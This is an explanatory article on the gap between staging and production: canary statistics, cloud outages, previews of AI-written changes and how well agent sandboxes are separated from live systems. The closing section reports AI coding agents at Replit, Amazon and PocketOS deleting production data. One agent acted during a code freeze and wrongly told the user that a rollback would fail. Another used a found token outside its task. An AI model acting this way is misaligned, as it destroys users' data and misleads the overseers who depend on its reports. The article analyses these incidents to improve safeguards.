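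The method still misses faults in physical routers and some faults that depend on message order or build up slowly. A single run may settle into one of several states, so Krentsel and colleagues suggest running it several times. An emulation like this might have shown Facebook in 2021 what would happen if every site lost its connection to the backbone, but only if the emulation had included the DNS servers' rule for withdrawing their addresses.

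### One new service among the real ones

Companies with hundreds of small services can avoid copying most of them. The ride company Uber once let developers start every relevant service on one machine, until there were too many services. It also tried a shared staging environment, but one developer's bad change could break it for everyone (Uber, 2024). Many teams also didn't keep their staging versions up to date, so a test could fail because of another team's old code.

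*Simplifying Developer Testing Through SLATE* (Srivastava, Srivastava and Rathi, 2022) describes Uber's alternative. If the online shop used it, a developer would install a test version of the checkout program next to the production version. Requests from a test account would carry a tag, which every program would pass on to the next. Routing software would send tagged requests to the test checkout and all others to the normal one. The test checkout would call the production login server and database, so the developer wouldn't have to keep copies of them. Uber deletes test versions after two days by default.

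This gives excellent parity for everything the new version calls, but it brings test requests into production. To avoid sending real drivers to fictitious passengers, Uber allows only test accounts in these tests. Services that can't share their databases, for legal or security reasons, use separate ones. If the routing information goes missing, the request goes to the normal version instead. This protects customers, but the test may then pass without running the new code, so Uber records which version handled each request.

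In 2022 a developer at Uber could run only one copy of each test version, so the method was unsuitable for load tests. Uber was experimenting with running several copies. The method would not have caught faults like OpenAI's or Microsoft's.

By 2024 Uber was using a related system to test every code and configuration change to more than 1,000 central services before accepting it. The system also runs each test on the current version. If both versions fail, the fault is in production or the test. If only the new version fails, the developer's change is probably the cause. Incidents per 1,000 code changes fell by 71% in 2023, but Uber had no comparison group, and other improvements to testing may have contributed. Few companies publish their incidents per code change, a figure close to the failure rate that someone approving a change needs.

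Retrying failed tests makes the results more stable but hides some faults. A test that passes 90% of the time will pass at least once in three attempts 99.9% of the time. But a change that makes a test fail half the time would still pass within three attempts 87.5% of the time.

A company can also use this kind of sharing outside production. In *No QA Environment, No Problem*, Chia describes how developers at ClassPass, a fitness booking company, test their changes in one shared environment.

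### Load tests with real customers

Facebook decided it could not model its load accurately, because its software, its users' habits and the connections between its services changed constantly. *Kraken* (Veeraraghavan et al., 2016) describes a system that uses real traffic instead. The system moves users from other data centres to the one under test in small steps. After each step it checks response times and errors, and it reduces the traffic if users are likely to suffer. Engineers learn how much the data centre can carry and which part reaches its limit first.

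Facebook later made such tests routine. @Scale's *Live Traffic Load-Testing* reports 80,000 tests a day across hundreds of individual services, as well as larger tests of whole regions.

These tests run on production itself, so they need no copy and use exactly the right hardware, settings and data. But they can start only after a change has reached production, and they need other data centres that can take the users back. Microsoft's faulty Windows fix was on its gateway servers for more than three months, so a live load test might have exposed it at a quiet time with engineers watching. The test might also have caused the outage early, because the partitions that should have contained the failure did not contain it.

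### What no budget buys

Increment's *Center stage*, a defence of staging, is too optimistic in claiming that staging can reproduce everything in production except users' behaviour and traffic.

Staging cannot copy how users will behave after a release. The shop could replay last week's orders through a perfect copy of production, but none of them would contain a gift note, because customers could not yet write one. Replay is therefore least informative about new features, which are often the reason for the release.

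The shop can't buy a copy of its payment company's system either. The practice service may answer instantly when the real one takes three seconds during the Christmas rush, and the payment company can change each one without telling the shop. Testing with a mock that answers slowly would help, but engineers have to guess how long the delay should be.

The shop also can't copy future production conditions at any price. It can set the clocks in staging to 29 February 2028, but it will still be testing today's programs with today's suppliers, and both will probably have changed by then.

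The law limits how freely the shop can copy its customers' personal data into staging, however much it spends. The shop can pay for masking or synthetic records instead, but these match production data less closely.

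## Do staged rollouts catch what staging missed?

A staged rollout tests a change with the real customers, data and payment provider that staging lacks, while the change can harm only a small share of customers. It catches a problem only if the harm appears among those customers before the rollout expands, and if the company measures that harm.

### How a pipeline decides whether to continue

Amazon's pipelines release a change to groups of regions called waves. The first wave is one region with few requests, to limit any harm. The second is a busy region, where customers are likely to use all the new code. Later waves cover more regions at once, three and then up to twelve in Liguori's example. In each region, the pipeline updates a single machine first, then usually updates at most a third of the servers at a time so the others can handle the requests.

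The alarm that triggers an automatic rollback combines measures such as failed requests, response times, memory use and logged errors. It also covers the team's other services, because a change to one can harm another. It stays active during the wait after each installation. A single machine handles too few requests to affect the figures for a whole region, so AWS gives it its own alarm. An hour's wait proves little if nobody uses the new code, so the pipeline can require a minimum number of requests, such as 100 to a particular function. These details date from 2020, but AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* still recommends the same kinds of rollout.

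Other companies run the new version beside the old one and compare the two. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, describe how this works at CloudKitchens, which processes food orders. The pipeline starts new servers, some with the new version (the canary) and some with the old version (the baseline). The baseline servers have to be new too, because a server that has just started uses memory and caches differently from one that has run for a week.

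A statistical test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the canary and the baseline. Suppose 8 of 1,000 requests fail on the canary and 2 of 1,000 on the baseline. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. With twice as many requests and the same failure rates, 16 failures against 4, it would occur about 1% of the time.

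Every check can also raise a false alarm. If a pipeline runs ten independent checks and each wrongly fails 1% of the time, it will reject nearly 10% of good releases. CloudKitchens at first rolled back a release when any check failed, which frustrated its engineers. Now only well-proven checks trigger a rollback, while newer ones alert an engineer or just record the result.

### What a small share can reveal

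Suppose the online shop receives a million requests an hour and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to the canary. If a fault affects one request in 50,000 at random, the chance that it affects at least one canary request in an hour is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000, or about 18%.

| Share sent to canary | Requests in an hour | Average number of faults | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
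| 5% | 50,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

Leaving the canary at 1% for 15 hours would raise the chance to 95%. But one failure seldom stands out. If 0.1% of the shop's requests fail anyway, for instance because customers lose their connection, the canary has about ten ordinary failures an hour, and the fault adds an average of 0.2. To distinguish that increase reliably from random variation, the shop would need about 22.5 million requests, which would take a 1% canary three months. A fault that affects 2% of requests adds 200 failures an hour to the usual ten, and the shop would notice within minutes.

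The shop might tolerate the rare fault, since it would spoil only 20 requests an hour after full release, but it could not tolerate a rare input that stops a whole system, like the flight plan that shut down NATS's program. Testers should create such inputs deliberately, because a canary might have to run for years before receiving one.

The calculation also assumes that failures occur at random. If one large customer's orders all fail and the shop assigns whole customers to the canary, a 1% canary has a 99% chance of missing that customer, however long it runs.

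Canaries can miss overload too. Suppose a new version of the shop's program makes twice as many database lookups, and the database is running at 60% of capacity. With the new version on 1% of servers, the load rises to 60.6%. It reaches 90% when half the servers have the new version, and the database fails before the release is complete. Counting lookups per request on the canary would reveal the doubling at once, but alarms on errors and response times would not.

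### How much canaries stop

CloudKitchens offers some of the best evidence that canaries work. Well over 75% of its outages used to begin with a bad release, and finding and undoing one could take more than an hour. In the third quarter of 2025, its canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases, 82% more than in the previous quarter, although canary releases rose by only 28%. The most common problems in the early months were crashes, memory shortages, and requests that failed or slowed down after someone changed the code that handles them.

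Not all of those releases would have caused an outage; Dauginis and Chen write that many "could have" harmed users. Figures for the payment company Stripe are uncertain in the same way. The blog post *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, but never disclosed how many rollbacks were false alarms. If Stripe's checks wrongly rejected nearly 10% of good releases, as in the example above, about 500 of the 1,100 were false alarms.

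The workplace messaging company Slack measured harm to customers instead. In mid-2023, 73% of the incidents customers noticed followed Slack's own changes, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Deploy Safety* (2025). Slack set out to detect a bad release before it reached 10% of its servers and to repair the damage automatically within ten minutes. Slack's *Deploy Safety* reports that by January 2025 the hours of harm to customers had fallen 90% from their peak. Measuring from the worst quarter overstates any programme's effect, because an unusually bad quarter tends to precede a better one, but a fall that large is unlikely to be only luck.

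Canary releases stop many faults that tests missed, mostly ones that cause frequent errors or delays soon after the new code starts running. But in three large outages, a gradual release gave little or no protection.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google added the faulty code to Service Control on 29 May 2025. The region-by-region rollout could not expose the fault, because the code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived.

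Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's copy of Google's full report, gives the timeline. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields to the database, which copied it worldwide within seconds. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The code had an emergency off switch, which they had applied everywhere within 40 minutes of the start. Smaller regions recovered first, and one of the largest took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

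Google promised to put all changes to critical programs behind feature flags, but these would not have exposed this fault without a policy with blank fields to trigger it. Google also promised to copy policy data to its regions gradually, with enough time to detect problems. The engineers noticed this failure so quickly that waiting even ten minutes after the first region would probably have confined it there. The drawback is that regions would briefly apply different policies, so a customer's new quota might take effect in one region before another.

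### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that carries visitors' traffic to customers' websites, released each customer's settings changes in several stages. At each stage, the servers had to stay within strict limits for errors and delays. But customers expect such changes to take effect quickly, so all the stages together took only five to ten minutes.

*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains how a harmful change passed every check. A series of changes, handled by two versions of the control plane, produced settings that the servers could not process safely. The servers loaded these settings and kept working. Each server kept the old settings until it had finished the requests that used them, then freed the memory. A latent defect in that cleanup crashed the servers, and by then the new settings had spread worldwide.

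The rollback copy was also bad because the system saved the current settings as the "last known good" version after a successful rollout, which replaced the safe copy with the harmful one. On each server, the crash also stopped the process that managed all the other processes. Reloading hundreds of thousands of customers' settings took about four and a half hours.

Microsoft first lengthened the wait at each stage, extending the whole rollout to about 45 minutes. But a longer wait helps only if it exceeds the delay before the harm appears, which engineers may not know in advance. At OpenAI, cached DNS answers hid the damage for twenty minutes, and Microsoft's gateway servers ran a defective fix for months. The more useful repair was to make the servers finish processing new settings before they report success. Microsoft expects this to expose bad settings within ten seconds at any stage.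 It also planned to give every server a separate process, called the Food Taster, that loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic, so that a crash there would not affect customers.

People can also bypass a check that works. Earlier that month, the same protection system stopped another set of harmful settings, but engineers then bypassed it during a manual cleanup. The resulting outage on 9 October affected about 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa.

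It remains hard to choose what a health check should measure. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an update on 30 September 2026 to gateways that connect customers' own networks to Azure. Each gateway has a spare, and the rollout was supposed to update one only after the other was ready. But the check declared a restarted gateway healthy before the gateway had recovered its routes, so the rollout moved on to the spare and some customers lost their connection. The day before, in Sweden, a different check was too strict. It restarted servers that could not reach their database, although the database was healthy, and left too few servers to handle the traffic.

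Another flaw in the September update was that its rules for gradual rollout did not cover restarting after a pause. Microsoft had paused updates for a group of gateways, and when the pause expired, many resumed updating at once. Their requests for settings overloaded the control plane.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's outage began with two changes, only one of which was rolled out gradually. To protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites, engineers began gradually raising the limit on how much of each request the company's servers inspected, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. During that rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off through the system that sends settings to every server within seconds.

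They followed the standard procedure and used an off switch that had worked many times before, but they had never used it on a rule that runs another set of rules. The program skipped that second set, as instructed, then failed when it looked for the results and found none. The mistake had been in the code for years.

According to Cloudflare (2025), the change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached all the servers by 08:48. The alarm came at 08:50, two minutes after the spread was complete, so a check of the servers' health could not have stopped it. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors until 09:12, a minute after engineers reversed the change. If the alarm had reversed the change automatically, the outage might have lasted four or five minutes.

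Turning off an unused testing tool seems less risky than changing how servers read customers' requests, which may be why the change to request handling was released more carefully. But the possible harm depended more on how many servers received a change at once than on how risky it looked. Cloudflare has since introduced gradual release for configuration, which also works for switches like the one that turned off the tool.

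When Amazon needs to release an urgent fix, it shortens the waits but keeps every step. Very experienced engineers review the change first, and people watch the rollout. This is slower than Cloudflare's route, but Amazon can still stop a faulty fix at the first machine.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In these outages, servers crashed or returned errors, which software can count. Harm to the quality of an AI model's work is harder to measure. Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for programming, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes:

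- On 4 March the company reduced the model's default reasoning effort, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
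- On 16 April it told the model to write more briefly. Weeks of internal tests had found no harm, but a broader set later included one test with a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The bug in the second change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Staff therefore missed it even when they tested the public version. The three changes also reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline and were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints.

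Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods for any change that might make the model less capable. Complaints alone would be a weak signal in a small rollout. Suppose 10,000 users receive a new version, and 10 of them would normally complain in a week. If the new version raises this to 15, the company learns little, because chance alone produces 15 or more complaints in about 8% of normal weeks. Among a million users, an increase from 1,000 to 1,500 would be unmistakable, but by then a million people would have the worse version.

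Scoring the work directly would need fewer people. If the share of tasks done correctly falls from 70% to 67%, a comparison of about 3,800 tasks on each version has an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A popular product handles that many tasks quickly, but somebody has to judge each result, and users' own projects seldom include a correct answer to check against. Indirect measures can help. Anthropic's second change also made the system reuse less stored text, and probably used up customers' allowances faster. A canary that compared reuse between versions in sessions resumed after an hour might have exposed the bug long before the complaints did.

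### Changes with no way back

An automatic rollback protects customers only if restoring the old version ends the harm. paddo lists cases where it doesn't, including sent emails, transferred money, deleted database columns and new versions of mobile apps, which a company cannot remove from people's phones.

A staged rollout can still limit the harm from some failures that staging missed. If a shop with 200,000 customers releases a change to 1% of them and it emails them a wrong price, the shop has to apologise to 2,000 people instead of all of them. In a mobile app, the company can put new features behind feature flags that it controls from its own servers, so it can turn a faulty feature off without waiting for users to update the app.

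Deleting a column from the shop's only order database is harder to roll out in stages, because every server uses that database. The shop could install the new program only on a canary, but the deletion would also affect the other 99% of servers. Restoring a backup would bring back the column but lose every order placed since the backup, unless the shop had kept a separate record of them.

The shop can avoid this by releasing the reversible part first. It can add a new column, copy the old data into it, and write to both columns while it gradually switches servers to reading the new one. If something fails, the old column is still complete. The shop should delete the old column only after every program that might need it has run, including the accounting program that runs once a year.

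## What does a sandboxed preview of an AI-generated change run?

Someone usually has to approve a change before its rollout begins. If an AI agent wrote the change, the approver's main evidence is often a preview, which is any output that shows what a change would do before anyone applies it. Many previews run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an AI system or its code can run without touching production. Some previews run the change on a small copy of the system, and others do not run it.

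### How agents propose changes

A coding agent starts with a request, such as adding gift notes to the online shop. It edits a copy of the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed change that people or other programs can review before merging it into the main code.

An operations agent starts with a problem in production instead. The web hosting company Vercel sells one that links an outage to the release that caused it and recommends a repair for a person to approve.

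In June 2026 Vercel announced that coding agents triggered more than half of all deployments on its platform, up from under 3% six months earlier. According to paddo, the company's chief executive put total deployments at around six million a day, but that figure includes previews. By default, Vercel creates a preview each time someone pushes edits to a pull request, so an agent that corrects its work ten times may produce ten previews and one production release.

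Some of these changes reach production without a person looking at them. Vercel's *Agentic Infrastructure* describes agents that write code, check it in a preview and release it "all without human intervention". At a Vercel conference, Arthur Viegers of Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reported that Shopify and Amplitude automatically review and merge 60–70% of low-risk pull requests, while a two-line change to authentication still goes to a person (talk summarised in Vercel, 2026).

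### Previews that run the program

The most common preview runs a set of tests in a container. The container holds the agent's copy of the code, the tools it needs and perhaps a small database with made-up rows. Mocks usually replace outside services.

*Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent typically runs only the tests in one repository (the collection of files for one program or group of programs). Suppose the shop keeps its packing-slip program in a separate repository. The agent can change the format of orders, update the checkout tests to match and pass them all, even though the packing-slip program can no longer read an order.

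A website preview runs a whole copy of the site at a temporary address, where a person or an agent can click through it. It uses separate settings from production, including the database address if the shop has set one for previews. If the shop promotes the preview, Vercel rebuilds the site with production's settings, according to Vercel's *Environments*, so customers receive a build that nobody has tried.

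The shop can instead build the site with production's settings, test it at a private address and release exactly that build. But this build can reach production data, so a test order becomes a real order. Vercel also makes the first deployment of any new project a production deployment, even if the command specifies a preview, so an agent that tries to preview a new site will publish it.

### Previews that only list or check

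HashiCorp's Terraform creates servers, databases and networks from written descriptions. Its "plan" command reads the current settings of the resources Terraform already manages, compares them with the new description, and lists what it would create, change or destroy (HashiCorp, *terraform plan command*). This is a good way to catch an unwanted deletion. If an agent meant to enlarge the order database but its change would replace the database with an empty one, the plan shows the replacement before any data is lost.

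A plan does not start anything, so it can't show whether a new server will work. It also can't show values that do not exist yet, such as the identifier the cloud provider will give a new server. HashiCorp's sample plan marks such values "known after apply". An agent can run the plan with options that narrow what it checks. One skips reading the current settings, which makes planning faster but may make the list of changes wrong, and another limits the plan to selected resources. A reviewer therefore needs to see the command as well as its output.

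AWS CloudFormation does a similar job for Amazon's cloud, and its previews are called change sets. A standard change set compares the new description with the last one and ignores anything people have changed by hand since. Suppose the shop's last description set the limit on database connections to 200, an engineer raised it to 500 during a sale, and an agent now proposes 300. The change set shows an increase from 200 to 300, but applying it would cut the limit from 500 to 300.

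AWS (2025) introduced drift-aware change sets, which also read the actual settings and would show the cut. But for passwords and other secrets, and for some types of resource, the comparison still uses the last description, according to AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*.

CloudFormation also runs up to six checks before it changes anything. Wrong syntax or a name that is already in use stops the operation, while four other problems, such as exceeding an account's quota, only produce warnings. AWS's *Validate stack deployments* lists well over a hundred resource types that the checks do not cover, including DNS records. The quota check covers limits that AWS sets for its customers, so it would not find an operating system limit like the one that stopped Kinesis. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that an update may still fail because of conditions that arise only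 when it runs.

Kubernetes offers a dry run, which sends a request to the real cluster without saving the result. The API server fills in missing values, checks the request against the cluster's rules and returns the finished object, according to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019). Some checks normally change records, such as a quota check that deducts what the request would use. Under *KEP-576*, the API server therefore marks the request as a dry run for its built-in checks, and rejects it if an added check is not declared safe for dry runs.

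The dry run uses production's version and rules, which a staging cluster may lack. But Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* notes that no programs start, controllers do not act on the new object, and the API server does not contact outside systems. A request to run a program that doesn't exist could therefore pass. OpenAI's telemetry service could also have passed, because no node would have sent any requests.

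### Branched databases

Some database services can make a branch, a separate copy of a production database, within seconds. The branch at first shares the original's stored data. When a program changes data in the branch, the service stores the new version separately and leaves the original unchanged. An agent can run its change on every real row, including malformed old records that synthetic data would miss.

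A database branch contains the data as it was at the moment of branching, and nobody else is using it. It may run on a smaller machine than production, and its cache starts empty, so timings can differ from those in production. It also exposes customers' names and addresses to the agent unless the service masks them.

### Imitated clouds and predicted results

Creating real cloud resources for every attempt is slow and costs money. LocalStack, a program that imitates many of Amazon's cloud services (AWS) on one computer, avoids this. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) used it to test infrastructure descriptions written by AI models, without the network delays and rate limits on requests that had slowed earlier tests. Production has both, so an agent's script that sends 5,000 requests in a minute might pass on LocalStack and fail on AWS.

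The study also corrected 117 of the 458 scripts that checked the results, because they contained errors or rejected valid solutions. A change may therefore fail a check because the check is wrong.

Trying to create the resources is still much better evidence than checking syntax. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) criticised earlier evaluations for stopping at syntax and introduced a benchmark of 153 tasks that also covers deployment. Every model reached a success rate above 90% within 25 rounds of feedback on its failures. Such feedback helps get a description accepted, but an agent that tests its repairs in a simulated environment will fix only the faults that can occur there.

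A language model can also simulate a single service. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a model writes each response during the test, so the test can include requests nobody anticipated. Recorded responses cover only requests that someone recorded, but they are faster, cheaper and always the same. The model may also invent a plausible response that differs from what the real service would return.

Other researchers train a model to predict the outcome instead of running the change. Su and colleagues, for example, trained one to predict which other programs a change will break. The usual method follows a map of known connections between programs and marks everything the change could reach. It doesn't show whether the change will break a connected program, and it misses connections that aren't on the map.

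On invented systems, the model had an F1 score of 0.571, and the map had 0.431. F1 combines the share of real breakages a method finds with the share of its warnings that are right. If the two shares were equal, the model would find 57% of breakages, and 43% of its warnings would be false. The map was better for connections it contained, so the two methods work best together. On real software libraries, a version of the model scored about 0.2 on breakages through connections missing from the map. The main comparison of agents used small models with three billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

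Even an unreliable prediction can help decide what to test. Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance that a new order format will break the packing-slip program. Updating that program in advance costs $500, leaving it broken costs $10,000, and testing it costs $50. Under Su and colleagues' rule, the update is worthwhile whenever the chance of breakage exceeds 500 ÷ 10,000, or 5%. Testing first and updating only if the program breaks is cheaper, at an average of $50 + 20% × $500 = $150. The calculation depends on the 20% being roughly right.

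Predictions may be least reliable for faulty changes, where they matter most. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the output of machine-learning programs, kept failed runs in its training data because a model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs. Agents may also use predictions badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) let agents choose at each step between simulating an action and taking it, and found that the agents of that time failed to use the simulations to plan ahead.

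### Changing one column in 200 million rows

Suppose the shop wants to offer twelve-year guarantees. An AI agent notices that the table of past purchases stores each guarantee's end date as a 32-bit number, which can't hold a date after 19 January 2038. The agent proposes a one-line command that changes the column to a 64-bit number. Both its reasoning and the command are correct.

The shop's database, PostgreSQL, has to rewrite all 200 million rows for this change. It locks the table until it finishes, so no other program can even read the table. At an assumed 200,000 rows a second, the rewrite takes about 17 minutes.

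| Preview | What happens to the command | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in a container | Runs on 1,000 rows in 5 milliseconds | All tests pass |
| Website preview | Runs on 20,000 rows in a tenth of a second | A guarantee ending in 2038 displays correctly |
| Terraform plan or change set | Does not run, as these tools manage the database server and not its columns | No changes |
| Kubernetes dry run | Does not run | The cluster would accept the job containing the command |
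| Imitated cloud | Runs on an almost empty table | Success |
| Predicted breakages | Does not run | A possible warning about another program that expects a 32-bit number |
| Branched database | Runs on 200 million rows in 17 minutes | Success, and perhaps the duration |
| Full-size copy with replayed traffic | Runs on 200 million rows while requests wait | Errors throughout the shop |

The branch does take the lock, but nobody is waiting for it. A reviewer could work out the danger from the 17 minutes, but not from "success" alone.

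In production, the shop receives a million requests an hour. If a tenth of them need this table, about 28 requests start waiting each second, and each keeps a database connection open. With a limit of 200 connections, all are in use after about seven seconds. Pages unrelated to past purchases then fail too.

A quick change can do the same damage. PostgreSQL takes a few milliseconds to add an empty column, but it needs the same lock during that time. If the accounting program is running a 20-minute report on the table, the command has to wait for the report to finish, and every later request for the table waits behind the command. A test on a full-size copy with customer traffic wouldn't reveal this problem unless the report was also running.

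The shop can set the database to stop waiting for the lock after two seconds, and can retry later. It can then switch to a new 64-bit column using the same reversible steps as for deleting a column, copying the old values in 20,000 batches of 10,000 rows. If each batch takes 50 milliseconds and is followed by a quarter-second pause, the copying takes an hour and 40 minutes, but customers can read the table throughout.

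PostgreSQL's manual describes these locks, so a person, an AI reviewer or a simple search for dangerous commands could find the problem without a preview. Successful previews provide no evidence about the problem, however many there are. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a rule that a claim about production can be no stronger than its weakest necessary evidence.

### When production changes after the preview

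A preview can become wrong between the time an agent creates it and the time someone approves it. Suppose a Terraform plan created at 4 p.m. shows the shop's connection limit rising from 200 to 300. At 5 p.m. an engineer raises the limit to 500 by hand, and at 6 p.m. a manager approves the plan, which would now lower the limit from 500 to 300.

A Terraform plan can be speculative or saved. A speculative plan is only for reading. Terraform makes a new plan when someone later applies the change, so the actions may differ from those the manager approved. With a saved plan, Terraform carries out the listed actions. According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, the company's hosted service discards a saved plan if another run changes Terraform's own record of the system first. The engineer's manual change does not alter that record, so it would not invalidate the 4 p.m. plan. The shop would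 have to make a new plan just before applying it, and ask the manager again if it differs from the approved one.

CloudFormation has a similar safeguard. When someone applies one change set, CloudFormation deletes the others for the same group of resources, according to AWS's *ExecuteChangeSet*.

Kubernetes gives each object a version number that changes with every modification. If an agent's update includes the number it read earlier and the object has changed since, Kubernetes rejects the update, according to support.tools' *kubernetes apply client side vs server side*. This would catch the engineer's change if the limit were stored in the object being updated. A newer method, server-side apply, records which tool manages each field. LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) explains that this method can report a conflict where one tool would otherwise silently overwrite another's setting.

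Code has the same problem. One agent may rename a function while another adds code that calls it by its old name. Both pull requests pass their tests, but the merged program fails. Suppose the shop merges 50 changes in an eight-hour day, a pull request waits four hours for approval, and any two changes have a 0.2% chance of conflicting in this way. Twenty-five other changes merge during the wait, so the chance that the pull request conflicts with at least one of them is about 5%. If agents raise the number of merges to 500 a day, that chance rises to 39%. A merge queue reduces this risk by retesting each change with those ahead of it, but it finds only conflicts that the tests cover.

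These version checks don't detect a rise in traffic or the start of a long accounting report. Both matter more to the column change than whether anyone has edited a setting.

### What each preview covers

Previews that run a program use today's date and start from a healthy system unless someone arranges otherwise. Previews that don't run a program test neither the effect of the date nor the effect of the system's starting state. The table compares the previews on the remaining differences between staging and production.

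| Preview | Size and traffic | Settings and versions | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in a container | Tiny, no customers | Chosen for the tests | Usually invented |
| Website preview | A few visitors | Preview settings | Whatever database the settings name |
| Terraform plan | Not tested | Live settings of managed resources | Not tested |
| CloudFormation change set | Some quotas only | Last description, or live settings if drift-aware | Checks whether some stores are empty before deletion |
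| Kubernetes dry run | Quotas only | The live cluster's version and rules | Not tested |
| Branched database | Full-size data, no customers | Often a smaller machine | Real, up to the moment of branching |
| Imitated cloud | Tiny, without real delays or rate limits | The imitation's own behaviour | Usually empty or invented |
| Model's prediction | Not run | Only what the model receives | Only what the model receives |

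## How well are AI agents' sandboxes separated from production?

Some previews need access to production. A Terraform plan reads live settings, and a database branch starts from live records. Kubernetes requires the same permissions for a dry run as for the real change, so an agent that can preview a change to a cluster can also make it. Sharing more with production makes a sandbox's tests more realistic, but each shared password, database or service is another way test work can damage production.

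Suppose the online shop's sandbox uses the production login server because imitating it would take weeks. To remove test accounts after each test, the agent runs a script that deletes every account with no orders. This also deletes the accounts of real customers who have registered but not yet bought anything.

In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, an AI agent deleted, or reportedly deleted, part of a live system. Nobody had tested the deletions, so these were not cases of a change passing in staging and then failing in production. They still matter here because an approver who reads that a change passed in a sandbox will usually assume that the sandbox is separated from production and that the agent's work so far has touched nothing outside it.

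### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build and publish apps by describing them to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying it out when the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune, the agent did this during a declared freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing.

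Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. The code freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr wrote that Replit's architecture could not enforce one. In a later announcement reproduced by PulseAugur, Replit explained that its apps had until then used a single database for development and production. The agent therefore faced no barrier to reaching live data.

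The agent's own account is less reliable. It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data, and Masad pointed out that users could restore backups with one click, as NDTV (2025) reports. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but because it was wrong about the rollback, which could be checked, this is weak evidence of its motives.

Replit soon introduced separate databases for development and production, initially in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit now prevents the agent from modifying the production database, but the agent can usually read production data through a read replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no changes. When the user publishes an app, Replit applies any changes made to the development database's structure to the production database. It first flags changes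 that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy of production, and waits for the user's approval.

Publishing still carries some risk despite this separation. If the agent has renamed a column and the user does not confirm the new name when asked, Replit deletes the column's data. Some older apps also kept sharing a database for almost a year after the incident, because copying an app used to copy its database address. The original, the copy and their published versions all used the same database until Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026.

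### Amazon, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, stopped working in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

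Amazon confirmed the interruption but blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. The two sides therefore agree that an AI tool was involved and that the permissions were too broad, but disagree about which caused the outage. Amazon called the interruption brief without giving a duration, and its public reply does not mention the reported deletion.

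The Financial Times reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon denied that this one affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

No account of the December incident mentions a sandbox. According to the Financial Times, the agent, Kiro, had the same permissions as the engineer, who did not need a second person's approval. By default, Kiro requests approval before it acts, so someone had probably approved the action or turned off that requirement. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

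### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when a credential did not match. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent then looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used this token to have the hosting company Railway delete the volume (a unit of storage) that held the production database, which took nine seconds.

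Railway confirmed the command and the source of the token in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had created the token to manage domain names and did not know it could also delete databases. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious.

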